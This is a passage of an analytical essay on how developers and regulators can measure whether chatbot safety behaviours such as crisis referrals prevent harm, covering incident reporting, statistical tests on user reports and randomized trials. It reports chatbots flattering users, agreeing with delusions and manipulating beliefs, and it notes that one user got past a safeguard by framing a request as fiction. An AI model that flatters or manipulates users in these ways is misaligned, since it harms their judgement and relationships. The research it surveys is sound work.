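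The best argument for incident reporting systems is that they reveal harms nobody was looking for. In RADAR, an American project, academic researchers investigate individual reports of side effects. They have identified dangerous reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and routine monitoring had missed, and some of their findings led to changes in drug labels. Chatbot developers could learn in the same way, because a worried relative might describe a kind of harm that nobody has defined yet and that a classifier searching for suicidal language would miss.

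A report can also show how a harm came about, for example that a user got around a safeguard by presenting a request as fiction. A developer can start fixing such a fault without knowing how common it is, as with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account.

Incident reporting depends on people being willing to report. Pilots can describe their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with the aviation regulator. In return, they get some protection from lawsuits and from penalties such as license suspension, and the system removes names before sharing reports. Gailmard and colleagues credit this approach with significantly improving aviation's safety culture.

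AI companies have less reason to be open, because a written statement that a model contributed to someone's death would greatly help a lawyer suing its developer. The European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. Gailmard and colleagues propose protecting companies that report promptly and openly, unless they were willfully negligent. This protection could also make it harder for a victim's family to hold a company to account.

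Voluntary systems receive too few reports, even with legal protection. Gailmard and colleagues therefore recommend requiring developers to report a narrow set of severe events, and letting users and other businesses report anything else voluntarily. If the mandatory category is too broad, serious reports can get lost among trivial ones. SB 53 follows the first recommendation, but its mandatory category is so narrow that it excludes nearly every harm that chatbots have so far been accused of causing.

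### What incident reports can't show

Incident reports alone can't show how often AI systems cause harm, because they don't show how much people use the systems and because an unknown share of harms goes unreported. Suppose one company receives 60 reports of serious harm in a year and another receives 20. If the first company has an easy reporting form and 6% of the people it harmed used it, the company harmed 1,000 people (60 ÷ 0.06). If only 1% of the people harmed by the second company reported it, that company harmed 2,000 (20 ÷ 0.01). The second company would have harmed twice as many people despite receiving a third as many reports. Gailmard and colleagues say that regulators need figures on how much people use a system to make sense of the reports about it. Those figures still wouldn't show how many harms went unreported.

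Reports also can't establish that a chatbot caused a death, because some users would have died whatever it wrote. Vaccine regulators have the same problem, since some people fall ill by coincidence soon after an injection. They treat reports as a reason to investigate. They can then use the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which draws on medical records to compare how often an illness occurs in people who did and didn't receive a vaccine, but nobody has built an equivalent for chatbots.

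Incident reports leave out the harm that safety behaviors prevent, which is their most serious limitation for judging those behaviors. If a helpline referral saved ten people and drove one away from help, the ten would have no incident to report. A developer that relied on incident reports might conclude that referrals do harm. Aviation partly addresses this problem by collecting reports of near misses, in which something stopped an accident at the last moment. The closest equivalent for a chatbot would be accounts from users who say they were about to hurt themselves and explain what changed their minds. Such accounts could suggest which replies to test rigorously, though people may be wrong about what stopped them.

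### Finding patterns in users' reports

A developer can sometimes learn about risk from reports without knowing the true rate of harm. Dai and colleagues describe *aggregated individual reporting*, in which people who use a particular system, or are affected by it, report their own bad experiences. Whoever runs the scheme combines the reports over time and commits to acting if they reveal certain patterns. Few existing AI databases meet this definition, because they cover many systems at once and nobody has to respond to the reports.

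American health officials already work this way with vaccines. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, in recently vaccinated people. Later analysis of reports from across the country showed that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that officials could have spotted this sooner by routinely breaking the reports down by age and sex.

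Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test for this purpose. It checks whether a group files a larger share of the reports than its share of the population would predict. To turn that into a statement about harm, someone has to assume a limit on how much more readily the group reports:

minimum relative risk = (share of reports ÷ share of users) ÷ highest plausible over-reporting

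Suppose teenagers make up 20% of a chatbot's users but file 35% of the reports that it encouraged self-harm. Their share of reports is 1.75 times their share of users (35 ÷ 20). If teenagers file at most 25% more reports for each harm than the average user, they experience harm at no less than 1.4 times the average rate (1.75 ÷ 1.25).

The calculation requires the makeup of the user base but not the total number of users or the share of harms that people report, which is a great advantage when most harms go unreported. Its weak point is the assumption about over-reporting, which the reports can't confirm. If teenagers might report twice as readily as other users, the minimum falls to 0.875, so they may not be at higher risk.

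Dai and colleagues designed the test to run continuously as reports arrive, while limiting the chance of a false alarm. When they tried it on records of vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, it identified groups already known to experience more harm in both cases, using a fraction of the data that researchers had originally needed.

The test compares groups with the average, so it would miss a chatbot that harmed everyone equally. A developer could partly solve this by treating users of a new version as a group. If a randomly chosen 10% of users received the new version and filed 25% of the reports, the developer would have good reason to stop the release. Random assignment would make the two sets of users equally inclined to complain at the start, so the over-reporting assumption would be much more reliable. The new version could still affect whether people complain. For example,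 users of a flattering model might file fewer reports even if it harmed them more.

### Whether a report leads to a change

A legal deadline for reporting an incident starts only once the company knows about it. If a family takes a year to find a chatbot conversation on a dead relative's phone, a 15-day deadline means the authorities may not hear about it for a year and 15 days. The San Diego overdose letters took months rather than days, but they told clinicians about deaths the clinicians didn't know of.

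Who runs a reporting system also affects what happens to the reports. According to Dai and colleagues, a developer that collects its own reports can change the model immediately but can also ignore them. An outside group can't change the model and has to rely on pressure. Mozilla, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, asked volunteers to report recommended YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly to the findings but never said whether it had changed its recommendations because of them. A large customer is in between a developer and an outside group. When a hospital system collected doctors' complaints about AI software that writes up appointments, it could pass the errors on to the developer and warn its own staff.

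Many simultaneous reports of the same problem may be more persuasive than any single case. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o so quickly partly because complaints spread on Twitter (now X), where likes and reposts showed how many people agreed. Reddit posts about delusions that had built up over weeks brought no such rapid response. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have had more to do with how easily each problem could be fixed, since OpenAI could undo an update in a day but had no quick fix for delusions. Social media also favors funny or shocking failures over gradual ones, such as a teenager slowly ceasing to talk to friends.

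Regulators can require action even when a problem attracts no attention. Of these laws, Article 73 requires the most action, because developers must correct the problem and authorities must respond. The European code requires companies to report their corrective actions, so officials can at least ask a company why it took none. SB 243 doesn't require a company to act on its count of referrals.

No regulator under these laws will tell a developer whether its models are involved in more serious incidents per million users than its rivals' models. Gailmard and colleagues suggest offering companies such benchmarks in return for reporting. The idea is promising, but a simple ranking would penalize the companies that make reporting easiest. To compare companies fairly, regulators would have to collect usage figures from every company and check how thoroughly each one looks for harm.

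They could also warn every developer when one discovers a fault. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already does this for software. In a program that began in 2022, it notified more than 7,600 organizations about weaknesses in their systems. According to Gailmard and colleagues, this led to the repair of more than 3 million weaknesses. A count of repairs is only a process measure, and software flaws are easier to describe and fix than a chatbot's habit of agreeing with delusions. But a developer could add a rival's failed conversation to its own tests within days if someone sent it the details.

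## Studies that measure what happens to users

A trial is the most direct way to learn whether a safety behavior prevents harm. Researchers change what the chatbot does for some people, leave it unchanged for others, and measure how both groups fare. Incident reports, by contrast, work back from a harm to the chatbot. No developer of a widely used chatbot appears to have published a trial of one of its safety behaviors. The closest precedent comes from a small mental health app.

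### Overcoming reluctance to use a crisis service

Koko is a service where people post about what is troubling them and other users suggest more hopeful ways of seeing it. In 2017, its bot followed a script rather than using a large language model. A classifier looked for posts by people at risk of serious, imminent harm, and human moderators judged the uncertain cases.

Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, tested a short addition to Koko's crisis referral. It worked like this:

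1. Koko showed everyone it had flagged a list of crisis services for their country and problem. The control group got nothing more.
2. The bot asked people in the treatment group how likely they were to use the services. Only 21.8% said "very likely".
3. The others could pick their reasons from a menu. The most common were that they just wanted to chat (53%), didn't want the police called (43%) or found their thoughts too intense (31%).
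4. The bot replied to each reason in a few sentences. People afraid of the police, for example, learned that emergency services visit in fewer than 1% of cases.
5. At least five hours later, Koko asked both groups whether they had tried any of the services.

Koko randomly assigned all 39,450 people who signed up over six weeks to one of two versions, and later flagged 1,580 of them. Comparing only those 1,580 is fair because the two versions were identical until Koko flagged a user.

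Only 41% of people answered the follow-up question. Among them, 48.9% of the treatment group had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the control group. If nobody else used one, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one more person using a service for every 23 who received the addition. The two groups were about equally likely to answer, so the effect is probably real, but its size depends on how many of those who didn't answer used a service. People at high risk also seemed slightly less likely to answer.

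The trial relied on what people said they had done and didn't measure whether the crisis services helped. One of the researchers was also a co-founder of Koko. Still, the trial came much closer to measuring an outcome than a count of referrals does.

A Dutch trial modeled on Koko's had less encouraging results. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) describes how the national helpline tested a similar message on its website in 2022. The 1,222 participants had scored high on a self-test for suicidal thoughts and had not said they were very likely to contact the helpline. Half received a message about their own reason for hesitating, with quotes from counselors and from someone who had sought help, and the other half received general advice. Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of those with the tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared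 with 35.7% of those with the general advice.

The results may differ because the Dutch trial asked both groups what was holding them back, while Koko asked only the treatment group. If the question itself helps, the Dutch trial could not have detected that benefit. The Dutch trial also counted only immediate clicks, while Koko's users had several hours to get in touch with someone. Chance may also explain some of the difference. A rough 95% confidence interval for Koko's effect runs from an increase of 1.5 percentage points to an increase of 17, and the Dutch one runs from a drop of 9 points to a rise of 4, so an increase of three points would fit both.

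People who received the tailored message in the Dutch trial did say they were more likely to contact the helpline later, but they may not follow through. Nepal and colleagues note that efforts to promote help-seeking have generally improved people's attitudes but not, on average, their behavior. A developer that asked users only whether they intended to call could easily conclude that a referral worked when it hadn't.

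Neither trial seems to have influenced chatbots much. Seven years after the Koko results came out, the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested still rarely asked why someone didn't want help.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have run a randomized trial of ChatGPT, though it didn't test ChatGPT's safety behaviors. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

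At the end of the study, the groups differed only slightly in loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on ChatGPT and problematic use. For example, people who used the neutral voice were 0.04 points less lonely than those who used text, on a scale from 1 to 4. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot.

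Even these small differences are hard to interpret, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent with ChatGPT, which was itself affected by the version people received. People given the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. If a voice made people lonelier by keeping them on ChatGPT longer, adjusting for time would hide part of the harm.

More worryingly, people who used ChatGPT longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or those becoming lonelier may have talked more. Randomly assigning some people a daily time limit would help separate these explanations.

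The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because every participant used it. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused the drop.

Other trials have compared chatbot users with people who weren't given a chatbot. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a trial by Heinz and colleagues in which users of a mental health chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that giving new and expectant mothers access to a chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression over a year. The trials tested different products on different people, so their results don't contradict each other. People on a waiting list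 know they are getting nothing, which can make the treatment look better than it is. Both trials tested a whole chatbot, so they provide little evidence about any one of its safety behaviors.

### Flattering advice about a real quarrel

A trial can isolate the effect of one behavior if researchers build two versions of a model that differ in little besides that behavior. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study flattery in three experiments with 2,405 people.

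In the most realistic experiment, Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned 800 people to a flattering version of GPT-4o that took their side or to one that didn't. Each person recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it with the model over eight exchanges. Those with the flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also about half a point (roughly 10%) less willing to apologize, try to put things right or change their behavior. Yet they rated the model's replies about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again.

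In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. The effects were larger there, and about the same whether people believed an AI or a person had written the reply, so labeling advice as AI-generated is unlikely to protect people from flattery.

These results help explain why OpenAI's A/B test of its flattering update looked so good, but they don't show how much flattery changes people compared with ordinary advice. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the two models' instructions. One model was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. The one-point gap could have arisen because the first model made people more sure of themselves, the second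 made them doubt themselves, or both. A third group using a balanced model would have shown which explanation was right.

The researchers chose ambiguous kinds of conflict for the live experiment, so it is also unclear how many participants were in the wrong. They measured participants' intentions only immediately afterward. To find out whether flattery damages relationships, someone would have to ask participants a month later whether they had apologized, and preferably ask the other person too.

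A developer can't yet turn a count of flattering replies into a count of harmed relationships. It might know that its model gave a million such replies, and that each makes people half a point less willing to make up on a rating scale, but not how many apologies that drop prevents.

### A month with a model that seeks a relationship

The UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran a longer trial of models that behave like a friend, for example by joking, claiming experiences of their own or showing an interest in the user's life (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*).

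The researchers took Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and found a pattern in its internal activity that accompanied this behavior. They added or subtracted the pattern at different strengths to make five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether people discussed personal or political topics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. About 89% of participants finished.

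In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. But people grew more attached, feeling increasingly sad when conversations ended, especially if they had a warm version. For every 23 people given a warm version rather than a cold one, about one more person came to like the model less while missing it more. The researchers call this a sign of dependency, but it describes the direction of someone's ratings and is not a diagnosis.

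After a month of conversations, emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, was about the same with warm and cold versions. The confidence interval rules out a difference larger than 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically vary). Social health didn't differ significantly either. People who discussed personal topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but fared about as well as a separate group who had only one conversation. This suggests that the personal conversations did little harm but were less useful than the political ones, though the comparison with the separate group wasn't randomized and is less certain.

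The most useful finding for developers may be that users' first impressions of a warm model are misleading. Ratings from single conversations, which developers often use in training, and A/B tests lasting a few days would both overstate how much people will like the model after a month.

As with the quetiapine letters, a reassuring average doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people. Suppose the warm versions had made 1% of their users worse by one standard deviation, a severe decline, and had no effect on anyone else. The average would have dropped by 0.01 standard deviations, far too little for the trial to detect.

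### Whether results outlive the models

By the time a study comes out, developers have usually replaced the model.

| Trial | People compared | When researchers measured the outcome | System tested | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroszewski and colleagues | 1,580 | Hours later | Scripted bot, 2017 | 2019 |
| Van der Burgt | 1,222 | Immediately | Web page, 2022 | 2024 |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | After four weeks | GPT-4o, released May 2024 | March 2025 |
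| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | After four weeks | Llama-3.1-70B, released July 2024 | December 2025 |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | 800 | Immediately | GPT-4o, released May 2024 | March 2026 |

How long a trial's results stay useful as models change depends on what the researchers varied. If they tested whether using ChatGPT harmed people in 2024 and found that it didn't, the result is weak evidence about ChatGPT in 2026. Results should hold for longer if the researchers varied how much a model flattered people and found that flattery made them less willing to apologize, because a newer model that flatters people just as much will probably have a similar effect.

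Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for the same friendly behavior and found that it was increasing. The median 2025 model was moderately warm, not far below the level at which people in the trial became most attached. Anyone could score this month's models in the same way and apply the trial's results to them, without waiting for another trial.

Developers can also do such research themselves before a model is out of date. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers counted manipulative cues in the model's replies, a process measure, and separately measured how much people changed their beliefs or behavior compared with a control group. A company that can run such experiments on manipulation could run similar ones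 on replies to people in distress, although recruiting suitable participants would be much harder.

### Why surveys can't settle cause

Asking people about the chatbots they already use is much easier than running a trial. Heo, McBride and colleagues published such a survey, *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, in August 2026. Nepal and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the survey, report that people's intentions to ask a chatbot for help with suicidal thoughts were largely unrelated to their intentions to ask other people.

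This is mildly reassuring, because if chatbots were replacing friends and doctors, the people most willing to ask a chatbot might be the least willing to ask a person. But some people are more willing than others to ask anyone for help, so those who intend to ask a chatbot would also be more likely to intend to ask a person. These tendencies could cancel out and leave no visible relationship, even if chatbots were keeping some people from getting human help.

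Surveys have the same difficulty measuring a chatbot's effect on harm. If a chatbot reduced every user's risk of self-harm by a fifth, but people with severe suicidal thoughts were more likely to use it, a survey could still find more self-harm among users than non-users.

| | Users | Self-harm among users | Non-users | Self-harm among non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe thoughts | 600 | 8% | 400 | 10% |
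| Mild thoughts | 200 | 1.6% | 800 | 2% |
| Everyone | 800 | 6.4% | 1,200 | 4.7% |

The chatbot helps both groups, yet users as a whole harm themselves more often than non-users. Researchers who had measured how severe people's thoughts were could correct for this, but not for things they hadn't measured, such as whether someone had just lost a job.

Following people over time lets researchers account for how people were doing at the start. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to lower well-being through less contact with other people. But in one of its analyses, of people who kept using social chatbots, heavier use at the first survey did not significantly predict well-being at the second after researchers adjusted for initial well-being. The direct link may therefore be weak, and something else could still explain the indirect one. Moving to a new city,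 for example, may lead someone to see fewer friends, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more.

Surveys are more useful for deciding what to test. They can show which people with suicidal thoughts turn to chatbots, what they hope to get and what puts them off calling a helpline. A developer could use the answers to design two replies to compare.

### How large a trial of deaths would be

Preventing suicide is the main purpose of a crisis referral, but even among people at high risk, suicide is rare enough that a trial would have to be enormous. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

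n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the risk of death without the new safety behavior and p₂ is the risk with it. The value 1.960 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real effect (the trial's *power*) at 80%.

Suppose 100 in every 100,000 people in the control group would die by suicide within a year, and the developer hopes to reduce this by 20%, to 80. Then p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.0008:

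n = 7.85 × 0.0017984 ÷ 0.00000004 ≈ 353,000

The trial would need about 706,000 people in total. On average, about 353 people would die in one group and 282 in the other.

| Outcome (assumed rates) | Without the new behavior | With it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide within a year, high-risk users | 100 per 100,000 | 80 per 100,000 | 353,000 |
| The same, with half the effect | 100 per 100,000 | 90 per 100,000 | 1,490,000 |
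| Suicide within a year, lower-risk users | 10 per 100,000 | 8 per 100,000 | 3,530,000 |
| Hospital treatment for self-harm within a year | 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |
| Contact with a crisis service | 40% | 45% | 1,530 |

A trial needs about four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. Not everyone in the treatment group will read the new reply, which shrinks the measured effect. If only half do, a 20% reduction among readers becomes a 10% reduction overall, and the trial needs nearly 1.5 million people per group.

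A large company still has enough users for such a study. OpenAI's estimate implies that about 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations with ChatGPT. But the company has no way of knowing which of them later died or went to the hospital.

### Outcomes a developer could measure sooner

Contact with a crisis service is the easiest outcome to study, because a trial would need only a few thousand people. A developer could give each version of a reply its own phone number or web link, all leading to the same helpline. The helpline could report how many people used each one without identifying them, and the developer wouldn't have to rely on users answering a follow-up question.

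The comparison would have to include everyone assigned to each version, not only those who kept talking. A very insistent chatbot might persuade half of its remaining users to call, but drive away so many others that fewer people call overall.

More calls to a helpline would also do little good if calling didn't make people safer. Some callers may find the line busy, or call it instead of a friend who would have helped more. A trial that counts calls is therefore most useful if other research has shown that the helpline prevents harm, just as counting immunizations is useful because vaccines work.

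The Koko and Dutch results do not establish whether asking about someone's reluctance to call works better than giving them the number again, so the two replies would be worth comparing. If 20% of people would call after one reply and 22% after the other, a trial would need about 6,500 people per group to detect the difference.

A *staged rollout* suits changes that a company has already decided to make. The company randomly chooses which users get the new version first and compares them with those still waiting. Everyone eventually gets the new version, but the wait has to be long enough for a difference to appear. With an eight-week wait, the trial of suicides in the first row of the table would need about 2.3 million people per group, because so few deaths would occur in that time.

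A company could also stage the rollout by region and compare public health statistics without looking up anyone's records. But the effect would be heavily diluted. If people who had discussed suicide with the chatbot accounted for a tenth of a region's suicides, preventing a fifth of those would reduce the region's total by only 2%, which ordinary variation between regions could easily hide.

### Linking trials to health records

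Researchers can follow serious outcomes more precisely by matching individual users to their health records. In the American trial of letters about quetiapine, they could do this because Medicare already held the patients' insurance claims. A chatbot company would need a trusted third party, such as a university or a statistics agency. It could work as follows:

1. The company asks all adult users, not just those in crisis, whether they would join a trial and allow a check of their health records.
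2. It randomly assigns those who agree to one of two acceptable replies, which they will see only if they show signs of suicidal thinking.
3. It sends the third party their names, dates of birth and a code for the version they were assigned, but no conversations. It also marks who was shown a reply, in a form only the third party can read.
4. Health authorities send the third party records of deaths and of hospital treatment for self-harm.
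5. The third party matches the two lists and gives the company only the totals for each version.

The list includes people who have never mentioned suicide, so nobody can learn anything about a person from seeing them on it. But the marks in the third step would be extremely sensitive, and a leak could do serious harm.

Many people would refuse to take part. If one in ten of the 1.2 million people at risk agreed, the study would have 120,000 participants, or 60,000 per group. That is enough to detect the assumed reduction in hospital treatment, but not the assumed reduction in deaths. Participants might differ from other users, but the comparison between the two versions would still be fair because the company would assign people to a version after they had agreed.

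Matching would also miss people who gave a false name or date of birth. Koko and the Dutch helpline deliberately don't collect names, which makes it easier to confide in them but prevents anyone from finding out later whether their users survived.

Outside researchers can't run a trial like this without a company's cooperation. Cheng and colleagues wrote their own instructions for GPT-4o. Kirk and colleagues needed access to a model's internal workings, so they used one much smaller than the leading systems. Working independently let both teams study questions that a company might avoid, but their participants were paid volunteers rather than people who had turned to a chatbot on their own. The MIT and Harvard researchers got closer to real products by working with OpenAI and Koko, whose employees or founders were co-authors.

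It would be sensible for the company to assign the versions and for outside researchers to hold the outcome data and analyze it. The researchers should publish their plan in advance and have a contractual right to publish the results. They would need to know who received which version and when, but wouldn't have to read any conversations, so an outcome trial could be less intrusive than much of the research companies already do on transcripts.

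### Whether such experiments are ethical

The most serious objection to randomizing replies in a trial of a crisis response is that someone might die who would have lived if they had received the other reply. Medical researchers usually answer that randomizing people is acceptable when experts don't know which treatment is better, because the researchers aren't knowingly giving anyone worse care. An independent board can watch the results and stop the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse.

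This justifies comparing two acceptable replies, but not withholding help that experts believe works. Koko respected this limit by showing both groups the list of crisis services. If the addition's nine-point effect applied to everyone, roughly 70 people in the control group who didn't use a service would have used one with the addition. But without the trial, Koko would have had no good reason to offer the addition to anyone.

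Consent is a harder problem. Koko's users had accepted terms that let it share their posts for research, but they hadn't specifically agreed to this experiment. Harvard's review board approved the analysis of existing anonymous data. Koko didn't ask for participants' ages, but its users averaged 18 in a separate survey, so many participants were probably minors. Jaroszewski and colleagues ask how much users should be told about experiments in health apps.

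The Dutch researchers obtained consent from every participant and excluded people under 16, but they asked for consent when visitors came to take a test for suicidal thoughts. Someone having such thoughts may not be able to weigh a consent form properly, and may leave if they have to complete one before getting help. Asking all users in advance, while most of them are well, would reduce both problems.

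Defenders of experiments can reply that companies already change how chatbots treat people in crisis, without asking them or measuring what happens. An OpenAI update that made ChatGPT more flattering reached hundreds of millions of people in a few days. In October 2025, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT answers suicidal users and published no evidence of what happened to them. If such a change is harmful, giving it to a random half of users at first would hurt fewer people than giving it to everyone, and comparing the two halves might reveal the harm.

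This argument is a good answer to people who object only to the randomizing, since they accept a greater risk when a company makes an untested change for everyone and learns nothing. It is a weaker answer to people who think users should have a say in either case, because having been careless with untested changes doesn't give a company the right to experiment. But companies already run A/B tests to see which version people like or return to, and Koko normally used its randomization tool for details such as the app's colors. If a company is going to run such a test anyway, it seems hard to object to also measuring whether users are safer, provided they have agreed to any use of their health records.

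Experiments on harmful behavior raise a different problem, because researchers deliberately expose people to something they suspect is bad for them. Cheng and colleagues limited the danger by choosing fairly low-stakes conflicts, such as quarrels over leaving someone off a guest list, and telling participants afterward what the model had been doing. Kirk and colleagues monitored participants' welfare throughout. A review board chaired by outside academics supervised the Google DeepMind experiments, in which the researchers told the model not to deceive people or make up misinformation. Such precautions are right, but they keep researchers from studying the people most likely to come to harm, such as someone who is losing touch with reality and talking to a model that flatters them.

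Users may also reasonably distrust a company's motives. A company that learns which reply leads people to call a helpline could learn from the same data which reply keeps them talking to the chatbot. It may also prefer not to find out that a reply led to deaths, for fear of lawsuits. Both are reasons to let outsiders choose which outcomes the trial measures and publish its results. Before the trial begins, the company should state which result would lead it to change the reply for everyone. Otherwise it could ask people in crisis to take part and then ignore the results.
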